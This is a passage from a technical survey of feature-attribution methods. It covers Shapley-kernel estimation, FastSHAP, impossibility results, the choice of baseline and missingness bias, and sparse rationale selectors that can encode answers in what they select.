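The Shapley formula contains no loss, but Lundberg and Lee showed that the same values minimise a weighted squared error. The surrogate is g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the features in S, and the loss is

Σ π(S) (v(S) − g(S))², with π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)].

C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. This loss is LIME's objective without a complexity penalty and with a different weighting, called the Shapley kernel. Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel gives nearly empty sets as much weight as nearly full ones, and it gives little weight to those in between. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014.

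For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error on these two sets would make the loss infinite, which forces φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + Σφᵢ = f(x) and so makes local accuracy a constraint. In practice, the software avoids infinite weights by using these two equations to eliminate two unknowns, then fits the rest by ordinary regression.

In the product example, the constraints give φ₀ = 0 and φ₂ = 1 − φ₁. The two remaining sets contain one feature each and have a weight of 1/2, so the loss is

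½φ₁² + ½(1 − φ₁)²,

which is smallest at φ₁ = 1/2. The attribution (1, 0) also satisfies the constraints, but its loss is 1/2 instead of 1/4. Symmetry enters through the weights, which depend only on the size of a set and not on which features it contains.

If we replace the infinite weight with a finite weight c, the slopes stay at 1/2, but the surrogate's output at (1, 1) is off by 1/(4c + 2). This error is 1/4 at c = 1/2, where all four inputs count equally, the same as in the equally weighted LIME fit. It falls to 0.024 at c = 10 and disappears only in the limit as c goes to infinity, where the penalty becomes a constraint. Lundberg and Lee's proof relied on such a limit and assumed without proof that the best attributions approach those for an infinite weight as c grows. Van Batenburg noticed the gap and proved the result by imposing the constraints directly.

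### Estimating the values

The sums have one term for every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets. For decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm that uses the trees' structure to explain a prediction from thousands of trees with hundreds of inputs in a fraction of a second. For other models, KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of the sets and solves the weighted regression on that sample.

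Estimated Shapley values can be inaccurate even when the exact values satisfy every property. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the public SHAP software with exact Shapley values on six data sets with six to ten yes/no features. The software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

KernelSHAP also has to solve a new regression for every prediction. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by training a neural network, the explainer, that takes an input and returns all its attributions at once. The obvious training data would be inputs with their correct Shapley values, but computing those is the expensive step. FastSHAP trains on the regression loss instead. At each step it draws an input x, a class and a random set S, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

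(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x))²,

with the sum over the features in S. It draws the sets in proportion to the Shapley kernel. The kernel's infinite weights can't be sampled, so local accuracy needs separate treatment.

One option is to correct the explainer's output by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. If the explainer returned 0.3 and 0.5 for the product function, the sum would fall short by 0.2, and the correction would give 0.4 and 0.6. The total is now exact although both attributions are still wrong. The correction can never increase the overall distance from the true Shapley values, and here it reduces it from 0.20 to 0.14. The other option is to add the squared shortfall to the loss with a penalty weight γ. Jethani and colleagues compared the options on census data and company bankruptcy data, measuring the average distance from reference values that they obtained by running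 KernelSHAP until it converged:

| How FastSHAP enforces the sum | Census | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Correction during training and use | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Correction during use only | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| Penalty only (γ = 0.1) | 0.0513 | 0.0474 |
| Neither | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

Here the exact constraint clearly worked better than the penalty, and the penalty made the estimates slightly worse than using neither. A much larger γ would enforce the sum more strictly, but Jethani and colleagues note that it would make training ineffective.

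With the correction, local accuracy holds exactly, but only for the chosen value function v. By default, v comes from a second network trained to imitate the model when some features are hidden, so the attributions add up to that network's output, which only approximates the original model's. Consistency and symmetry hold only as far as the explainer has learned the true Shapley values, and learning them perfectly would require unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation. A present feature with no influence may not get zero, as it would under the exact formula, because the correction adds the same amount to every feature.

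On three tabular data sets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best competing estimator needed at least 200. FastSHAP needs one pass through the explainer. The difference is largest for images:

| Minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 453.69 | 1,089.50 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 0.04 | 0.04 |
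| FastSHAP, training | 693.57 | 146.49 |

At these speeds, training pays for itself after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

Jethani and colleagues dropped the correction for images, so local accuracy no longer held exactly. True Shapley values required too much computation, so the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of each image and measured how quickly a classifier's accuracy fell. FastSHAP did better than all seven competing methods on this test, on both data sets. But adding the same number to every attribution changes the sum without changing the ranking, so a test based on rankings can't detect a violation of local accuracy.

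### Objections to the properties themselves

Symmetry is debatable when features have a natural order. If education affects income, an analyst may want to credit education first and credit income only with what it adds. Using a fixed order does this, and van Batenburg's counterexample shows that it keeps the other three properties.

Local accuracy forces a method to divide joint effects among single features. At (1, 1), the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the product x₁x₂ both have Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2), although each feature adds 1/2 on its own in the average and neither has any effect alone in the product. Removing one feature at a time distinguishes them, giving (1/2, 1/2) for the average and (1, 1) for the product. But that method fails on a function that returns 1 if at least one feature is present. Removing either feature changes nothing, so both get zero, whereas the Shapley values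 are again (1/2, 1/2). Local accuracy ensures that the whole output is credited to the features, but it hides whether they work together, separately or as substitutes.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods built on the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods may come from the axioms they share, so it is weak evidence that either is right.

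### What the attributions cannot reveal about nearby inputs

A positive attribution does not reliably mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero does not reliably mean that the feature has no effect, though people often read them that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

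One feature is enough to show the problem. Take three models at x = 1, with 0 as the baseline:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness fixes the attribution at 1 in each case, but a small increase in x raises the first output, barely changes the second and lowers the third. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution and any local behaviour, some model has both, provided that the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, and the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest.

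They state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of a right answer among the rising models, and the sensitivity the same among the falling ones. The theorem gives

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already achieves 1.

This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the resulting change and at detecting which features had a large effect. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly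 beat guessing on images.

A defender can reply that the attribution of 1 is correct in all three rows of the table, because it measures how far the output at x lies above the output at the baseline. On this view, the theorem challenges how people use the values but leaves the axioms intact. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the methods work for linear models, but they document this misuse in a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. They also consider completeness poorly suited to such questions, since a sum measured from a distant baseline contains little information about small changes.

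An alternative is to change the feature and run the model, which answers the user's question directly but takes a lot of computation. For a model with ten features whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%.

### Features that settle a prediction and score zero

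Huang and Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order of importance. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. All other features are irrelevant.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

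| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| **x₁ = 1** | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees that output whatever the value of x₂, so only x₁ is relevant. As in SHAP, v(S) is the average output with the features in S fixed, and all inputs are equally likely. This gives v(∅) = 3/4, v({x₁}) = 1, v({x₂}) = 5/4 and v({x₁, x₂}) = 1. Fixing x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if x₂ is not fixed and lowers it by 1/4 if x₂ is already fixed, so the Shapley value of x₁ is zero. The Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4. Together with v(∅), these values sum to the output, 3/4 + 0 + 1/4 = 1, even though the only relevant feature has a value of zero.

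To find out how common this is, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs, but counted by input, the misranking occurred in only about 10% of cases. For models trained on the six data sets, the share of inputs with a misranking ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that misranking occurs for functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proved that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score.

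The arithmetic is correct, but the word "irrelevant" can mislead. In the example, x₂ makes a large difference when x₁ = 0, and Shapley values include this effect because they average over cases in which x₁ is unknown. They measure how each value shifts the expected output, while relevance concerns what guarantees this particular output. Still, a user who wants a different output from this model has to change x₁, and a user following the scores would try changing x₂ instead.

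The critics no longer blame the axioms. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function and proposes a remedy that keeps the Shapley formula. The new value function v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂}, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, as the critics want.

The repair has two drawbacks. These scores always add up to 1, whatever the model's output, so they no longer break down the prediction as Lundberg and Lee intended. Checking whether a set of features guarantees a prediction can also be much harder than averaging outputs. A computer can quickly find ordinary Shapley values for one class of logical circuits, but Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant in these circuits is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method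 is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist.

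## What stands in for a missing feature

The missingness property gives an absent feature zero credit, but the value function v(S) defines what counts as absent. That definition depends on the baseline an analyst substitutes for the features outside S.

In the product function x₁ × x₂, 0 has so far stood for "absent", and the Shapley values at (1, 1) were (1/2, 1/2). Suppose the baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), so that an absent x₁ still becomes 0 but an absent x₂ becomes 1. The output is now 0 with no features present, 0 with only x₂, 1 with only x₁, and 1 with both. Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 in either order, and adding x₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values become (1, 0), even though the model, input and axioms are the same. The second feature gets no credit because its baseline value equals its actual value, so removing it leaves the input unchanged.

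### Fixed values, averages and draws from the data

The simplest baseline is a fixed value, such as zero for a number or black for a pixel. Another is each feature's average over the data, although the average may be a value that no one in the data has. If half of all applicants own a home, for example, the average for home ownership is 0.5, but each applicant's value is either 0 or 1.

An analyst can also draw many replacements from the data and average the model's outputs over them. Marginal draws copy the absent features from randomly chosen people. Conditional draws copy them only from people who match the explained person on the present features. For a 22-year-old applicant with an unknown length of employment, marginal draws would sometimes fill in 35 years, whereas conditional draws would use the employment lengths of other 22-year-olds. Marginal draws can also take each absent feature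 from a different person, which treats all features as independent.

The table shows these options applied at (1, 1) to the product function and to a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, half the people have features (0, 0) and the other half have (1, 1).

| Replacement for absent features | Shapley values, model x₁ × x₂ | Shapley values, model x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
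| Fixed values (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Averages (1/2, 1/2) | (3/8, 3/8) | (1/2, 0) |
| Marginal draws, each feature from a different person | (3/8, 3/8) | (1/2, 0) |
| Marginal draws, all features from one person | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional draws | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Conditional draws give x₂ credit even in a model that ignores it, because x₂ always equals x₁ in these data and so is enough to predict the output. They also give both models the same attributions, because the models agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs these draws produce. Marginal draws distinguish the models, but only by running them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data and for which training provides no correct answer. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, describe the choice as a tension between being true to the model and being true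 to the data.

The terminology is also inconsistent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses "interventional" for marginal draws, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for draws that follow a causal model of the data.

A stricter option is to replace the missing features with the worst possible values. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to select a set of features that preserves the prediction. During training, the other features can be replaced with a fixed baseline, conditional draws, or nearby values that an attack chooses to change the prediction. In the product function, x₁ alone preserves the output of 1 if the baseline for x₂ is 1, but not if an attacker can set x₂ to 0.

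### Shared axioms, different attributions

The uniqueness theorem determines a single attribution for a given value function v, but it doesn't determine which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this makes the theorem meaningless as a reason to prefer any particular Shapley method. Each method satisfies the axioms for its own v, but its attributions can violate the same axioms when they are applied to the model f. For example, a feature that the model never uses can get a nonzero attribution, which violates the dummy axiom.

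One demonstration of the problem used data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features. The linear model used only three of them: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave the other seven features zero attribution, but the conditional version gave them non-zero attributions. An auditor relying on the conditional version could have wrongly concluded that the model used a patient's sex.

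Conditional draws are also hard to compute, because they need people in the data who match the patient on the fixed features. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, then fixing any one of them leaves only that patient. The first feature fixed gets the whole difference between the patient's output and the average output, and later features get nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would cause this for all ten features. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match must be.

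Marginal and conditional draws come from the same distribution when the features are independent. If the model is also linear, replacing missing features with their averages gives the same attributions as either kind of draw. These conditions rarely hold in practice.

Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Adding x₁ raises the output by 125 if it comes first and by 215 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 170, and x₂ gets 46. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry, and both account for the full 216. Sundararajan and Najmi trace the difference to a further axiom that each method satisfies. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that when a model depends only on the sum of its features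 and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to the feature values, here 5 to 1. Shapley values instead satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature increases, a higher value of that feature never lowers its attribution.

### Missingness bias

In an image, whatever replaces a missing region can affect the prediction as if it were evidence. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the whole picture, so it cannot skip a region. When half of each picture was black, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were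 blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with its content.

The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. They then removed the top-ranked patches according to each of four explanations: the network's own, one from an identical network with a different random start, one from a different type of network, and a random one. Predictions changed at roughly the same rate in all four cases, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

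A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a tester can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the predictions stayed spread across the classes, and the model's own explanation clearly beat the other three. Its explanations also agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but only because this procedure uses no colour.

### Training a model to accept gaps

Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, and its own explanation then scored best on the removal test too. This took a full training run of about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

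*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a reason to train this way even if the user only wants to explain the model as it is. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token. The training data never contain the mask, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random initial weights and the training settings. Every explanation then compares the output for the real word with this arbitrary number, although people expect explanations to reflect what the model learned from data.

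Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six data sets, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points. In models without this training, averaging over plausible replacement words from another language model often lost over ten points more accuracy than the best removal method, which was either using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the removed words.

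Explanations often scored worse after the training. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 52 points before the training and 36 after. Hase and colleagues attribute the higher score before training to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find removals that push the confidence to an extreme. If so, the lower score is a more accurate measure of the explanations.

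*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) found no loss of performance from similar training, but the training took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two tasks. Without this training, the models did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always guesses the most common class. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives its networks for tabular data a list of the hidden features along with the masked input, so that they can distinguish a real zero from a hidden value. It hides features at a rate that varies randomly between 0 and 1, adds cases with everything or nothing hidden, and doubles the maximum number of training passes.

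Training a model on inputs with hidden features teaches it to handle missing features and determines how it interprets them. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) proves that the best possible masked model returns the probability of each class given the features that remain. Many training inputs look identical once some features are hidden, and the prediction with the lowest loss across them is the share of each class among them. A masked model therefore has the same effect as filling in hidden features with conditional draws, and it can likewise credit unused features. If a network were trained on the (0, 0) and (1, 1) data with features hidden at random, it would learn to return 1 when x₂ = 1 and x₁ is hidden, even if it used only x₁ on complete inputs.

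### Correcting the outputs afterwards

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the vector of class scores z with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for an input with gaps matches the original prediction for the complete input. With two classes, this means fitting six numbers. The loss is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor solution.

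The bias is the divergence between the class frequencies with and without missing values, which is zero if the frequencies are equal. On one medical data set, a tree-based model had a bias of 0.102. The software's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.213, retraining on inputs with missing values lowered it to about 0.006, and MCal lowered it to 0.00002.

This measure can penalise correct behaviour. If a model labels 60% of complete scans healthy, its best guess for a blank scan is always "healthy", which gives a divergence of 0.51. A model that guessed "healthy" at random 60% of the time would score zero. Better evidence comes from brain scans, where the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved more of the model's confidence after the correction. However, those explanations describe the corrected model, which can respond differently from the original.

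### The baseline can decide which method wins

Baselines also affect the tests that compare explanation methods. The deletion test replaces features with a baseline, from highest attribution to lowest, and sums the model's outputs along the way. A lower total is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a higher total is better.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion and insertion tests with 11 baselines, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50 and 6,000 of a vision transformer. The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much with the baseline that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the baseline. The insertion ranking was steadier for the ResNet, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images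 unlike the training data, because the test starts with an image that is all baseline. The steadier ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles such images.

A linear model shows the cause. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10, so the best order removes x₂ first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives this order because it multiplies each weight by the feature's value. If the test instead subtracts random noise between 0 and 1, the output falls by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂. The best order then removes x₁ first, which is the order plain gradients and SmoothGrad give. Picard and colleagues state both results for linear models in general, but they add the noise instead of subtracting it, which would reverse the best order in the second case.

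### No baseline is neutral

A neutral baseline would remove a feature's information without creating an input unlike the model's training data. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both. Most of them still carried information for the network, since the ResNet often predicted some class with confidence when given an image made up entirely of the baseline.

Realistic fill-ins fail for a different reason, which is that they can replace the evidence with more of the same. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator asked to fill in the background will paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that makes every activation in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off than the other baselines, but the image differs from network to network. The constants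 in the last layer can still give some classes higher scores, and an image that produces near-zero activations on its own may still contribute evidence when it covers only half of a photograph.

No fixed baseline value is neutral, even in a linear model. The attribution of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline, so changing the baseline changes the attribution unless the weight is zero. With a black baseline, for example, the pixels of a black object get zero attribution because they equal the baseline.

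Some experiments suggest that the choice of replacement has little effect on faithfulness. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trained a network to rank features using blur, noise, zeros or all three as replacements, and the faithfulness score stayed between 0.450 and 0.468. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, also found little difference in faithfulness between a baseline of zero and one of averages. But it warns that the attributions from two baselines need not be correlated, even when their faithfulness scores are similar.

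The definition of absence also affects how clear people find an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight definitions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The zero baseline had the best average deletion score, but the odds that a reviewer would call its explanations clear were 43% below the average. With independent draws, those odds were 52% above the average. No definition reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

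The baseline still has to fit the question. *OperatorSHAP* notes that zero means "no heat" in a model of heat flow, but zero permeability blocks the flow in a model of fluid moving through rock. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other fixed traits, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit. A regulator who suspects age discrimination would need a baseline with a different age, because a shared age gets an attribution of zero even if the model relies on it.

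## Sparsity: explaining with few inputs or few internal parts

An attribution can be too long to read even if it matches the model, satisfies every Shapley axiom and uses a sensible baseline. For a small image of a handwritten digit, the attribution has 784 numbers, one per pixel. People want short explanations because they can check a few items against what they already know. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), which tried to give the field a common vocabulary, lists sparsity among the main ways to make a model interpretable.

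Sparsity scores often measure the share of features an explanation uses, but how easy it is to read depends on the number of features. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* points out that 10 features out of 100 and 50 out of 500 count as equally sparse, although 10 are far easier to read.

### Counting coefficients or adding up their sizes

The L0 penalty is λ times the number of non-zero coefficients. It penalises lack of sparsity directly, but a gradient-based optimiser can't use it because the count stays the same as a coefficient shrinks from 3 to 0.001, then drops by one when the coefficient reaches zero.

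The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Its slope is the same at every coefficient size, so it keeps shrinking a useless coefficient until it reaches zero. The slope of a penalty on squares fades near zero, so that penalty leaves many tiny coefficients.

The price of L1 is shrinkage. Suppose the best value of a coefficient without any penalty is a, a positive number, and the optimiser minimises (a − φ)² + λφ. Setting the derivative to zero gives φ = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Every coefficient that survives loses λ/2. With L0, keeping the coefficient costs λ and dropping it costs a², so the optimiser keeps it at full size whenever a² exceeds λ. In this table, λ is 1 for L1 and 0.25 for L0, so that both penalties remove coefficients below 0.5:

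| Best value without a penalty | With L1 | With L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

L1 also distorts the proportions between the remaining coefficients. The largest was 5 times the smallest before the penalty and is 25 times the smallest after it. This is why LIME refits its coefficients after choosing features with the Lasso, which uses an L1 penalty.

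### Selecting words that suffice

A network can also learn to choose the features. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads a text and picks some of its words, called the rationale. A predictor receives only those words and has to predict the label, such as a star rating. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. If zₜ is 1 when the selector picks word t and 0 otherwise, the two networks minimise the average of

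‖prediction from the selected words − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|,

where y is the true rating. The λ₁ term is an L0 penalty on length. The λ₂ term counts the switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases. Three neighbouring words in mid-sentence cost 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, and three scattered words cost 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient either, so the selector outputs probabilities. Training samples a few selections from these probabilities, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more likely.

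Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews averaging 145 words, with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Annotators had marked which sentences dealt with each aspect in about 1,000 of the reviews. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96% of these fell in the right sentences. A neural attention model reached 81% and a simpler word-based classifier 38%, each with 13% of the words. For palate, the selector reached only 80%. These results show that the selector found the right part of the review, which is a looser standard than finding the words that determine the prediction. Lei and colleagues also state that they assume a short selection is interpretable, so they did not test whether it is.

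*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a later form of the length penalty, which penalises the difference between the share of words selected and a target share. This discourages empty selections, but it also pushes the model to select the full target share from a review that one word would be enough to classify.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

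Lei's predictor must predict from the selected words alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) turned this requirement and its counterpart into two scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales. Let p be the model's probability for its predicted class, and R the selected features.

- Sufficiency = p(full input) − p(only R). A value near zero is good, because R alone preserves the prediction.
- Comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without R). A high value is good, because the prediction needs R.

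Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree completely. Take R = {x₁} at the input (1, 1), with removed features set to a baseline of 0. For the product function, the output is 0 whether we keep only x₁ or remove it, so sufficiency is 1, the worst value, and comprehensiveness is 1, the best. For the function that returns 1 if at least one feature is present, the output is 1 in both cases, so both scores are 0, which is the best value for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness.

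Selecting both features gives perfect scores for both functions. The full input always scores well, so these scores are of little use unless the explanation's length is limited.

The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently. The security paper kept the top features and randomised the rest, and its own model did best on three of five data sets. When it randomised the top features instead, the best method was Occlusion, which hides features and records the change in output.

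### Answers encoded in the selection

Training for sufficiency can produce poor explanations, because the predictor learns from whatever the selector picks. *FR* (2022) describes one such failure, in which the predictor learns to get the right label from uninformative words, so training does not push the selector to pick better ones. To prevent this, *FR* uses the same text encoder in both networks.

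Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more serious form. The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the answer itself and pass it on through its choice of features. The product function is enough to show how:

| Input | Output | Features that settle the output | Selection used as a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | x₂ | nothing |
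| (0, 1) | 0 | x₁ | nothing |
| (0, 0) | 0 | x₁ or x₂ | nothing |

In the last column, the predictor returns 1 if any feature is visible and 0 if none is, without using the feature's value. Both columns give perfect predictions, but the code selects 0.25 features per input on average, while the real evidence takes 1.25. Any length penalty therefore favours the code. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature.

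They then trained L2X, a popular selector, on handwritten digits, letting it select only one pixel per image. Its predictor classified 96% of the digits correctly. No single pixel can distinguish ten digits that well, so L2X must have encoded the digit in the position of the pixel it selected.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a predictor trained on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether to hide each feature. Random hiding is unrelated to the answer, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. Retraining a predictor on the selector's own choices, a common check, would fail here because the new predictor could learn the same code. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the EVAL-X way and then trains the selector against it. INVASE is an earlier selector with an L0 penalty, and BASE-X is REAL-X with the usual joint training:

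| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X differs from REAL-X mainly in how the predictor learns, so comparing them locates the fault in the joint training. In the product example, a predictor trained on random subsets returns a probability of 1/2 when it sees only x₁ = 1, and 1/4 when it sees nothing, so the code now produces errors. With the usual log loss and λ below about 0.29, selecting the features that determine the output gives the lowest total of error and sparsity penalty.

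When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54% under EVAL-X, close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than INVASE but fewer than L2X. On one synthetic data set, 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and 22.0% for L2X.

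### A natural loss with the wrong minimum

A subtler code leaves out just one feature. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will survive, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can pick the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the rest, without ever picking troponin itself. The predictor then infers the troponin result from which of the two it receives.

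Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, prove that the loss itself is at fault, for any feature that matters only through the range it falls in. They call it a switch feature. One of their examples is a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C:

1. The intended solution selects the temperature every day, because sales depend on it.
2. A network needs an input of fixed length, so a hidden temperature has to become some marker, usually 0.
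3. Change the selector so that it hides the temperature on warm days, and change the predictor so that it treats the marker as "warm".
4. The predictions stay the same, and each warm day now uses one feature fewer. The loss falls by λ times the share of warm days.

The intended solution therefore does not minimize the loss, however small λ is. Without losing any accuracy, the two networks can omit the switch feature for at least as large a share of inputs as fall in its most common range. The theorem shows that such a solution exists, but training may not find it.

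In experiments by Ellinson and colleagues, the methods often omitted the switch, the variable whose sign determines which other variables matter. Each sign occurs half the time in the three synthetic data sets they used, so the theorem allows a 50% omission rate. INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of all the important features. Correcting only the switch would have raised this to over 99%, so almost every important feature it missed was the switch.

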